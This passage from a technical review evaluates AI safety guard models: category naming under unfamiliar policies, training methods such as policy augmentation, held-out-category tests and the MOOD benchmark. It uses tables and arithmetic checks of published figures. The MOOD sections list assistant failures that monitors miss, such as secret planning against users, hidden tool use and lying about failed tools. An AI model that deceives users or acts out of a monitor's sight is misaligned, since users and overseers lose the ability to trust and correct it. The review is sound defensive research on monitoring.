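| ShieldGemma-9B / Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
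| Granite-Guardian-8B / Granite-8B-Instruct | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.86 |

The general model had the higher F1 on the financial messages in four of the five pairs. A stricter threshold in the guards can't fully explain this. Llama-Guard-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost the same precision, but the guard caught 55% of the harmful messages while the general model caught 83%. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct beat ShieldGemma-9B on both precision and recall. In the ShieldGemma-2B pair, the guard had perfect precision but much lower recall than the general model, which could reflect a stricter threshold.

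The results for naming the violated categories are more mixed. The next table gives category F1 in the same order, calculated only on harmful messages.

| Pair | Aegis | AILuminate | Do-Not-Answer | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
| Gemma, 2B | 0.61 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.19 |
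| Gemma, 9B | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Granite, 8B | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.14 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.43 |

General models named categories better than their guard counterparts in all five pairs on Do-Not-Answer, but four of the five guards did better on the financial policy. These category-naming results only partly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that general models consistently do better on unseen policies.

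The pairs also aren't perfectly matched. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 from a base version of Llama 3.1, so the guard lacked the instruction-following training that the instruction-tuned model in the comparison had received. "Seen" is a loose description for ShieldGemma, because its developers trained it on only four types of harm.

### Training a small model on Aegis

Liu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, measuring Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before and after ordinary training on Aegis. Its category F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.80 on the Aegis categories but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 on the financial categories.

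For safe/unsafe verdicts on the financial messages, F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.71, as precision rose from 0.38 to 0.99 and recall fell from 0.98 to 0.55. Much of this change looks like a shift in the decision threshold. Before training, the model appears to have flagged almost everything. Afterwards, it missed 45% of the harmful messages but raised almost no false alarms.

The researchers report only one precision and recall for each model, not recall at a fixed false positive rate, so it's unclear how much a lower threshold would raise recall.

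The trained model's miss rate varied widely by category. It missed 92% of violations of financial services impartiality and 74% of confidential disclosures, but only 17% of messages involving personal information, a category that Aegis covers. Some of these categories may be hard for any model, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also missed 39% of the impartiality violations. Still, the pattern suggests that the trained model relied on the harms it learned from Aegis.

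The category scores are stronger evidence that the model stopped using the policy text. It flagged 83% of the messages involving personal information, yet its F1 for naming that category was 0.02. If each message violated one category, guessing among the eight codes would be right about one time in eight, so a score this far below chance must have come from a systematic error. Personal information is S9 in the Aegis list and S7 in the financial list, which has no S9. The most likely explanation is that the model detected the harm but wrote S9, the code it had memorised.

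Memorised codes may not be the full explanation. The same model had a category F1 of only 0.16 on AILuminate, even though the paper lists violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate under the same codes in both taxonomies.

### Category deletion and guideline editing

Liu and colleagues propose Augmented Policy Training (APT), which varies the policy during training so that memorised answers stop working. They kept all 24,096 Aegis training examples and added one altered copy of each, for a total of 48,192.

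Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If a message is unsafe, at least one category it violates is kept. For example, the original policy puts a question about injecting drugs under S5. If sexual content and illegal weapons are deleted, drugs become S3, and the correct answer changes from "unsafe, S5" to "unsafe, S3". To get both versions right, the model has to look up the code in the prompt.

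Guideline editing applies to safe messages. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet process each one as follows:

1. Find the category that the message comes closest to violating, and change its definition so that the message violates it.
2. If no category is close enough, write a new one that covers the message.
3. If the message is harmless under almost any policy, leave the policy and the label alone.

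For example, a request for a list of insulting words was safe under the original harassment category. The edited definition forbids lists of insults that people could use to bully others, so the correct answer becomes "unsafe". A question about whether people may eat any animal led to a new category on the ethical treatment of animals.

Editing produced 7,752 of the altered copies, of which 4,788 had a new category and 2,964 had a changed definition. About 30% of the new categories concerned manipulation, and others covered deception, impersonation, academic dishonesty and labour exploitation. Deletion produced the remaining 16,344 copies.

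Deletion never changes the verdict, and editing only changes it from safe to unsafe. The training data therefore includes mild messages that become unsafe when a rule is added, but no serious harms that become acceptable when an operator removes one. Inan and colleagues included examples of the latter kind when they trained the original Llama Guard. Liu and colleagues left them out because rewriting a policy to permit a harmful message is harder to automate reliably. A guard trained with APT may thus adapt better to stricter policies than to looser ones.

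### What the altered policies changed

The table compares each model before training, after ordinary training on Aegis and after APT.

| Measure | Llama 1B, before | Llama 1B, ordinary | Llama 1B, APT | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, ordinary | Gemma 2B, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis F1 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AILuminate recall | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
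| Do-Not-Answer recall | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Financial precision | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Financial recall | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Financial F1 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Aegis category F1 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| AILuminate category F1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Do-Not-Answer category F1 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
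| Financial category F1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

For Llama, APT gave the best F1 on the financial messages with almost no loss on Aegis. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.83, compared with 0.65 for Llama-Guard-3-8B. Its F1 for naming the personal information category rose from 0.02 to 0.82, which is consistent with the model looking up codes again.

The results for Gemma are weaker. APT brought financial F1 back to 0.80, but the untrained model already had 0.81. On Do-Not-Answer, the APT version had lower recall than both other versions, and the untrained model was better at naming categories. Llama's large gain is partly due to how poorly it did before training.

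An ablation, which tests parts of a method separately, shows what each change contributed to Llama's verdicts on the financial messages:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary, with duplicated examples | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Category shuffling | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
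| Deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Deletion, editing and shuffling | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Duplicating the examples didn't help, so the gain doesn't come simply from more training. Deletion alone raised recall with almost no loss of precision.

Editing alone made the model flag far too many messages. The researchers write that it flagged all of them, but their figures don't quite fit that. A model that flags everything has a precision equal to the share of harmful messages in the test set. The untrained Llama caught 98% of the harmful messages at a precision of 0.38, so they can make up at most about 39% of the set. Flagging everything would therefore give a precision of at most about 0.39, not the reported 0.50.

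The over-flagging probably comes from a new shortcut. With editing alone, a changed policy always comes with the answer "unsafe", so the model can learn to flag any message that comes with an unfamiliar policy, such as the financial one. Deletion adds 4,138 safe messages with changed policies, which makes that shortcut less reliable.

Part of APT's higher recall may also come from a larger share of unsafe examples, which editing and deletion together raise from about 51% to 67%. A control with the same share of unsafe examples and unchanged policies would show how much this matters.

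The financial policy also wasn't entirely new to the project, because the researchers used 800 other financial messages for validation while developing the method. Two other benchmarks avoid this problem, but they contain only harmful prompts. On medical prompts, Llama's recall was 0.95 before training, 0.94 after ordinary training and 0.99 after APT. On AIR-Bench, which is based on regulations and company policies, it was 0.90, 0.60 and 0.77. APT avoided some of the recall loss caused by ordinary training, but Llama-Guard-3-8B identified the categories more accurately on both benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.30 and 0.54, compared with 0.14 and 0.23 for the APT-trained Llama.

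### Training on many taxonomies

Developers can also train on many policies instead of altering one. In *GSPR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined datasets that together had 19 taxonomies and 167 policies. Each prompt listed a sample of the categories in its dataset's taxonomy, always including the correct one. Some prompts also listed an extra category called "others".

They trained the guard by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward was

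reward = format × (α₁ × verdict + α₂ × category),

where "verdict" and "category" are 1 if correct and 0 if not, "format" penalises badly formed or long-winded answers, and the two weights add up to 1.

The researchers also trained versions without some of these features. The table gives the percentage of correct safe/unsafe verdicts on four datasets whose taxonomies weren't in the training data.

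| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 86.89 | 92.70 |
| Fixed policy, verdict reward | 91.56 | 91.75 |
| Varied policies, verdict reward | 92.75 | 92.98 |
| Varied policies, verdict and category rewards | 91.02 | 92.06 |
| The same, after practice on worked examples | 92.84 | 93.11 |

Varying the policies during training improved accuracy by about 1.2 points over using a fixed policy, with both base models. For Qwen3-8B, fixed-policy training was worse than no training, which resembles what happened to Gemma's financial recall. Even the best version improved on the general Qwen3-8B by only 0.4 points.

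Rewarding the model for naming the right category made its verdicts less accurate on unseen taxonomies, by 1.7 points for one base model and 0.9 for the other. Accuracy also fell on familiar taxonomies. This is close to a direct test of whether learning fine labels improves the coarse decision, and it showed no improvement here. The comparison isn't exact, because the versions also had different format rules, and each figure comes from a single run. Training on 1,383 worked examples more than offset the loss, but the final version was only about 0.1 points ahead of the one trained without a category reward.

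These tests are also fairly mild, because datasets such as Do-Not-Answer and OpenAI's moderation data mostly contain familiar harms, even though their taxonomies were new to the guard.

Other results differ on how far policy training carries over. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to the training data raised a small guard's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on the benchmark those policies came from, but only slightly on two others. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a guard that checks web agents against written policies transferred better, with accuracy of about 93% on domains in its training data and 90.8% on domains left out. The rules and actions in that test probably had a similar form across domains, which would make the transfer easier.

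Some developers have also addressed the gap that APT leaves. Song and colleagues built 1,908 training groups that each pair one image with a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it, so a model can't predict the answer from the image alone. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call a similar idea "Contradictory Example Training" in *CoPE*, and report that their 9-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger general models in seven areas of harm.

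### New image categories and model size

Image guards show the same kind of overfitting. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained guards with 2 and 8 billion parameters on ten categories, one of them "safe". An operator can add a category without new images by writing a definition and a few text examples.

A test of this used eight new categories, including alcohol, gambling, guns and cults. The larger guard did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o, and did best with four examples. The smaller guard tended to keep using its original categories even when the prompt defined new ones. Some of the eight overlapped with the training categories, which already included weapons and substance abuse, so gambling and cults are better tests.

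Large models can also overfit to their training policy. LLaVAGuard, an earlier image guard with 34 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.92 on sexual images but 0.00 on images of weapons and of people hanging themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that its training was too uniform because each image had only one question and answer. For their own model, they wrote six per image, some about the image's content and some about the policy, so that the model would keep its general ability to understand images.

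### Labels as part of the input

*GLiGuard* takes category names as input in a different way, putting a marker before each name and processing the names together with the message. A small network turns the internal state at each marker into a score. The same network scores every category, so a new name doesn't require a new output. In a conventional classifier, each category has its own fixed output, so adding a category means adding and training another one.

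That makes it technically possible to add new categories, but GLiGuard may not classify them accurately. Its developers trained it on one set of 14 harm types, tested only combinations of the tasks it already supported, and left other moderation taxonomies to future work. With so few category names in training, the network could memorise them, just as a language model can memorise a policy.

GLiGuard's developers measured how the harm categories affect its verdicts. The model labels a prompt unsafe if it predicts any harm category, and this rule raised average F1 from 87.0 to 87.7. F1 rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, which contain many clearly harmful prompts, but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation data, which has more borderline cases. On replies, the rule made no difference on average. The categories caught some harms that the safe/unsafe output missed, but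 they also caused false alarms.

### Specialised guards and general models

If training on a fixed taxonomy can weaken a model's use of policy text, a general model with a good prompt might be the better guard. Mariaccia and colleagues argued for this in 2025 after asking general models whether prompts were harmful, without giving them a detailed policy. GPT-4 caught about 85% of the harmful prompts on average across the eleven harm categories in BELLS, while Llama Guard 4 caught about 63%. The best specialised system overall, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

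GPT-4 had some advantage because the researchers had also used it to help label the dataset, although they kept a separate evaluation set. General models did badly where common sense isn't enough to identify harm. Llama Guard 4 caught 46.7% of requests for expert advice, while the six general models caught between 3.3% and 30%. A request for medical or legal advice doesn't look harmful unless a policy treats it that way, and Meta's policy includes specialised advice.

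The gap between specialised and general models has since closed, at least for detecting harmful replies. In *BELLS-O*, published in June 2026, average detection across eleven categories was about 95% for Qwen3Guard, 93% for Granite Guardian and 90% for GPT-5.2. The Qwen3Guard figure is for its strict mode, which also counts "Controversial" replies as unsafe. Detection rates don't measure how many harmless replies each model flagged, so they aren't enough to determine which is better overall.

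OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard combines the two approaches, since it is a general reasoning model with further training in applying policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right for every policy:

| Model | Accuracy across all policies |
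|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The scores look low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The improvement over the original gpt-oss models is large, at 14 points for the bigger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, so specialised training doesn't have to make a model worse at applying policies. But this is an internal test, and OpenAI doesn't say how closely the test policies resemble those used in training.

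The gains were smaller on public data. The larger model's F1 rose from 80.4% to 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and from 76.7% to 79.3% on ToxicChat. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher on ToxicChat, at 81.0%.

*SafePyramid* (2026) independently tests both gpt-oss-safeguard models and three other guards that accept custom policies. The gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better when the prompt contained only the context relevant to one rule than when they had to search a full policy and work out how its rules interact, so finding the right rule is a large part of the difficulty. Even with only the relevant context, the models still had trouble with policies that define unfamiliar concepts.

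Accuracy also varies between collections of custom policies. *AdaGuard* reports that its 4-billion-parameter model was 89.30% accurate on AdaptiveSafety but 71.82% accurate on DynaBench, another test with custom policies.

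## Detecting harm in categories left out of training

To find out how a guard model handles harms that nobody thought to write a rule for, researchers can run a held-out-category test. They remove whole categories of harm from the training data and then test the model on them, much as BREEDS did with subclasses of photographs.

Guards already in use are poor subjects for testing whether a classifier can detect harms left out of its training. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have trained these guards on vast safety datasets, so it's hard to find a harm that is new to them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public test prompts but 33.8% on newly written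 ones, possibly because its training data included the public prompts. Researchers who want to be sure a category is new to a guard therefore have to train their own, ideally two that differ only in whether the training data included that category.

### How to hold out a category

The researchers should remove a whole branch of the taxonomy, not just one subcategory whose close relatives stay in training.

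Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much such near neighbours can inflate a result. The study trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 datasets of harmful requests, attacks on AI systems and harmless text. Two of the datasets contained plain harmful requests. The classifiers caught 71.1% of these requests when the two datasets were held out one at a time, but only 44.6% when both were held out together. For two other kinds of attack, removing the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by only about a point, so the effect depends on how closely the datasets resemble each other.

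Removing everything with a given label may not be enough, because annotators may have filed similar prompts under another heading. One check is to compare the words of each test prompt with those of every training prompt. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use Jaccard similarity for this:

similarity = words in both prompts / words in either prompt.

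A comparison of whole datasets found that about 10% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9 to some training prompt in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. Word overlap misses paraphrases, so a careful audit should also search for prompts with similar meanings.

The tester also has to decide whether to keep harmless prompts on the same subject in training. If they stay, the guard trains on many questions about, say, banking that are all labelled safe, and it may learn that the subject is harmless. If the tester removes them too, the subject becomes unfamiliar to the guard. Both are reasonable tests, but they can give different results.

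Ideally, the held-out category should come from the same dataset as the other categories. Datasets differ in format and style, and Fomin could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A guard might therefore fail on a new category because the style is unfamiliar rather than because the harm is new. A familiar style can also raise its score. Fomin's classifiers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets missing from training.

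Both guards also need the same false positive rate, because a guard that flags more messages of every kind can keep its recall on fraud even though it has become worse. In an extreme case from Fomin's results, a detector caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text. Fomin's comparison of 71.1% and 44.6% doesn't fully meet this standard, because it lacks matching false positive rates for the two figures.

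The effect of pretraining is harder to control for. A guard's base model has already learned about fraud from its pretraining data, and if it is a chat model, its developers have probably also trained it to refuse fraud requests. Comparing two guards built from the same model still isolates the effect of the removed examples. But if recall stays high without those examples, the reason may be pretraining rather than the other harms in the guard's safety data. To find out which, researchers would also need to test the base model before any safety training.

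### Four topics removed from WildGuardMix

Islam and Surdeanu ran one of the few direct tests of whether a safety classifier detects kinds of harmful request left out of its training. Their small classifier, LEG, labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that support the label. They randomly chose four risk topics in WildGuardMix, trained an 86-million-parameter version of LEG without the examples annotated with those topics, and compared it with a version trained on all the examples.

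| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

LEG detected three of the four topics about as well without training examples as with them, but its F1 on copyright fell by 25 points.

If each score covers only the harmful prompts on that topic, precision is always 1 and recall can be calculated from F1. Recall for copyright would then have fallen from about 77% to 45% when the copyright examples were left out of training. The samples are probably small. The smallest test set that fits both copyright scores has 31 prompts, of which LEG would have caught 24 with the copyright examples in training and 14 without them. A single prompt could account for the change in the fraud score, and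 another for the change in the violence score, which would explain why the violence score rose when the violence examples were left out.

This experiment tests the effect of topic coverage in the training data. It doesn't test fine-grained labels, because both versions of LEG learned only from safe/unsafe labels. The topic annotations only determined which examples to delete.

Training also kept some topics similar to the removed ones. WildGuardMix has a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm, which is very close to disinformation. Cyberattacks and the theft of private information have a lot in common with fraud, and hateful prompts sometimes mention violence. Copyright has no obvious match, but the closest may be the topic on organisations' confidential information, which also concerns material that someone isn't supposed to share.

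Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe intent rather than memorising each topic's vocabulary. The three good results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that LEG relies on words such as "steal", "fake" or "kill", which appear in harmful prompts on many topics. LEG does depend partly on individual words. When the researchers masked the three words it had marked most confidently as unsafe, its F1 on the WildGuardMix test set fell from 87.1 to 77.0.

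The LEG version trained on all of WildGuardMix flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, some of which contain alarming words. The paper gives no false positive rate for the version trained with four topics removed, so that version may have kept its recall partly by flagging more prompts in general.

A developer could add the missing copyright rule to the prompt of a guard that reads policy text. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) motivate their guard with a similar case, in which a user asks how to download Netflix shows without paying and a guard not trained on intellectual property lets the question through. They trained RSafe to reason about a list of categories before giving its verdict, then tested it on WildGuardMix, which they had left out of training. Its F1 was 0.772 with its usual categories and 0.823 with WildGuardMix's own categories in the prompt.

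This test is looser than LEG's because RSafe's training had already covered most of the harms in the unseen dataset, such as violence and hate. Zheng and colleagues also don't report results for copyright separately, so it's unclear whether the written rule helped with the kind of harm that LEG missed.

### Noticing that a harm is unlisted

A guard model can correctly classify a message as harmful without detecting that the harm is missing from its list of categories. If the list has no fraud category and the model labels a phishing email "unsafe, privacy", the "unsafe" label is correct, but the operator doesn't learn that a category is missing.

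In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for text and images to recognize harms outside the categories it is given. They annotated about 87,000 examples using a taxonomy of 11 categories and 28 subcategories. During training, they randomly removed categories from the list in the prompt. The model had to give the correct category's code if it was still listed, and otherwise say that the harm was outside the list and suggest a name for it.

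Yu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of up to 1 for the category part of the answer. Half of that was for judging correctly whether the harm was on the list. The other half was for the correct code or, if the harm was unlisted, for a good name. To score a name, they used a language model to measure its similarity in meaning to a set of synonyms for the true category. A name that is close enough to at least one synonym earns

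(highest similarity − 0.7) / (2 × (1 − 0.7)),

so a similarity of 0.85 earns 0.25 and a perfect match earns the full 0.5. A second, more lenient rule gives some credit for a name that is fairly similar to the synonyms on average. When human experts compared pairs of suggested names, they agreed with the ranking from this score more than 80% of the time.

The researchers used seven test sets labelled with five taxonomies and removed half the categories from each taxonomy. The table gives averages over the seven test sets for the two tasks about unlisted harms, with names scored out of 100. The first column is the average F1 for ordinary safe/unsafe verdicts on text prompts.

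| Model | Safe/unsafe F1 | F1 for noticing that a harm is unlisted | Score for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 90.0 | 62.3 | 21.4 |
| ProGuard-3B | 88.5 | 49.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 | 43.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 26.4 | 13.0 |

The four models detected harm about equally well but differed greatly in how well they recognized that it was unlisted. The general models tended to wrongly assign harmful prompts to one of the remaining categories. These errors matter to developers who want to find out what their taxonomy lacks, but not in applications that only block unsafe content.

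ProGuard's lead is less impressive than it looks. Yu and colleagues trained it on this exact task, while the two general models, both of which have newer successors, were only given instructions. If half of the harmful test items belonged to removed categories, a model that always answered "unlisted" would get an F1 of 67, above ProGuard-7B's average. The true share is unclear, since half the categories may not contain half the items.

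Naming the left-out category was even harder. ProGuard-7B averaged 21 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on two of the seven test sets.

The test also doesn't show that ProGuard can detect new harms. Yu and colleagues removed categories from the list in the prompt but not from the training data, so ProGuard was trained on examples of fraud even when "fraud" was missing from its list. It learned to compare a familiar harm with an incomplete list. This is useful for a guard that has to work with many taxonomies, but a held-out-category test would also have to remove the category's examples from the training data.

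### Guard models and unfamiliar misbehaviour

Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark with a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and seven test sets containing kinds of failure that the training set leaves out. These are failures by the assistant, such as deceiving the user, rather than categories of user request, so MOOD is only indirectly relevant to harm taxonomies. It is still one of the most careful tests of how guards handle kinds of failure they were not trained on.

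To check for leakage, the researchers gave a language model a description of each failure and had it search samples of the training data. It found matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of the guard's training conversations for six of the failures and in 7.8% for the seventh, in which the assistant tries to control the user. They attribute most matches to the model's mistakes. But the failure with the most matches was also the one the guards caught most often, so some leakage may have helped there.

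They then fine-tuned pretrained language models as guards. Each guard gives a conversation a score S, and the researchers set the threshold t so that it flags 1% of safe conversations similar to those in training:

P(S > t) = 0.01 for familiar safe conversations.

The table shows recall at this threshold for a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with two added detectors.

| Failure by the assistant | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis detector | With Mahalanobis and perplexity detectors |
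|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the user into harmful behaviour to gain control | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Complying with a jailbreak | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Planning in secret against the user | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Using a tool without telling the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a failed or missing tool | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
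| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The same guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations in the categories it was trained on, so its recall fell by about two-thirds on the categories left out. That drop is an average, and recall on the left-out categories ranged from 83% to zero.

Feng and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with no specialised safety training. They gave it a written set of principles and had it score how well each conversation followed them. It caught 13.6% of the unfamiliar failures on average. This gives a rough idea of what pretraining and a written policy can do without safety examples, but the comparison is harsh because the model sometimes gave safe conversations very bad scores, which forced the researchers to set a strict threshold. Most of the other base models had zero recall at that threshold.

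### Detectors for unfamiliar conversations

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a conversation differs from the training data, not whether the conversation is harmful. It is meant to catch some of the unfamiliar conversations that the guard mislabels as safe.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's internal activations, which are a long list of numbers h. The researchers recorded h at the last token of each safe training conversation, then calculated the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The distance of a new conversation is

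D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

If h is a single number, its Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. If h contains several numbers, the distance also accounts for how they usually vary together. For example, many adults are 190 cm tall and many weigh 50 kg, but an adult with both measurements is very unusual and would have a large Mahalanobis distance.

The perplexity detector is a language model that the researchers trained to predict the text of safe conversations. If it gives the N tokens of a conversation the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, the perplexity is

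exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Higher perplexity means the text is harder to predict and so probably less like the training data.

The perplexity detector averages over the whole conversation, so it is weak when only a few words are unusual. Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, which gives a perplexity of 2. If five of them drop to 0.01 because the assistant claims that a failed order went through, the perplexity rises only to about 2.4. The detector helped more with flattery, which affects far more of the words.

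The researchers added the detector's score to the guard's:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score.

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never had to tune it on the unseen failures.

The Mahalanobis detector raised average recall on the seven failures from 31.3% to 38.1%, and both detectors together raised it to 39.2%. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 39% to 45% because its averages also include unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. The detectors help more when the operator accepts more false alarms. In the paper's averages, both detectors together added 1.8 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 6.1 points at 2%.

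A larger guard also helps, but it takes more compute to run. With both detectors, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard based on Qwen2.5 caught an average of 29.9% across the seven failures, slightly more than the 28.5% that a 32-billion-parameter guard caught alone. Running five guards and taking the highest score didn't help, because the five made nearly the same mistakes.

Even with the detectors, recall stayed below 10% on the hardest failures, which were insecure code and both kinds of deception about tools, although these conversations were deliberately unfamiliar.

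### False alarms on harmless novelty

Most unfamiliar conversations are harmless, so a detector of unfamiliarity will raise false alarms. Feng and colleagues measured this with safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector.

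The 1% false positive rate in the main results therefore applies only to familiar conversations. An operator whose users start writing in a new language or about a new subject could face far more false alarms. The guard's perfect score on Swahili isn't entirely reassuring either, because the researchers didn't test it on harmful Swahili conversations, and it may classify any Swahili conversation as safe.

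Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector reduced false alarms to 7.6% and left the paper's average recall unchanged at 44.8%. The researchers argue that developers can do the same for any new kind of input once they have checked that it is harmless. A language is easy to recognise as a single kind of novelty, but real traffic probably contains many smaller kinds, each of which would need its own check and its own examples. The detectors seem better suited to choosing conversations for human review than to blocking them automatically.

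### More varied training data

Developers could also train on more kinds of failure and hope that the guard gets better at detecting other kinds too. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven test sets to the training data and measuring recall on the others. The near-neighbour problem arises again here, because two of the seven sets concern deception about tools, and training on one helps with the other.

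To allow for this, they compared two approaches. In the first, they trained a separate guard on each of the other six failures and counted a conversation as caught if any guard flagged it. In the second, they trained one guard on all six together. Both approaches benefit when a training failure resembles the one left out, so any advantage of the single guard should come from the variety of its training data.

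| Failure | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Complying with a jailbreak | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Secret planning | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

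The single guard was much better on secret planning and hidden tool use, about the same on most other categories, and worse on jailbreaks. Results for the other base models were similarly mixed, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone.

That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. The comparison favors the six separate guards because each has a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. Compared with the original guard, the extra data raised average recall on the seven failures by about 20 points, while the two detectors raised it by about 8. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the extra data added about 13 points. Some of this gain must come from similar failures, but a developer who adds categories to a taxonomy would also benefit from similar categories.

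As with LEG, these gains come from a wider range of examples. All the guards learned only to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming each kind of failure would have helped further.

### Which unseen harms guards catch

Similarity to the harms in training seems to be the best predictor of whether a classifier will detect a category left out of training. Fomin's classifiers lost much of their recall without the one similar dataset in training, and LEG did well on the three topics that had similar topics in training. In MOOD, the guard did best on replies that push the user towards harmful behaviour, which resemble the harmful replies in its training set.

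Similarity to harmless training data may matter just as much. In MOOD's training data, tool calls always succeed and are labeled "safe", and the guard classifies a conversation containing a lie about a failed call as another safe tool call. Copyright violations may be missed for the same reason. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to harmful prompts, so harmless requests about books and songs presumably stayed in the training data when Islam and Surdeanu removed the copyright violations. A prompt asking for the full text of a novel would then most resemble a harmless request.

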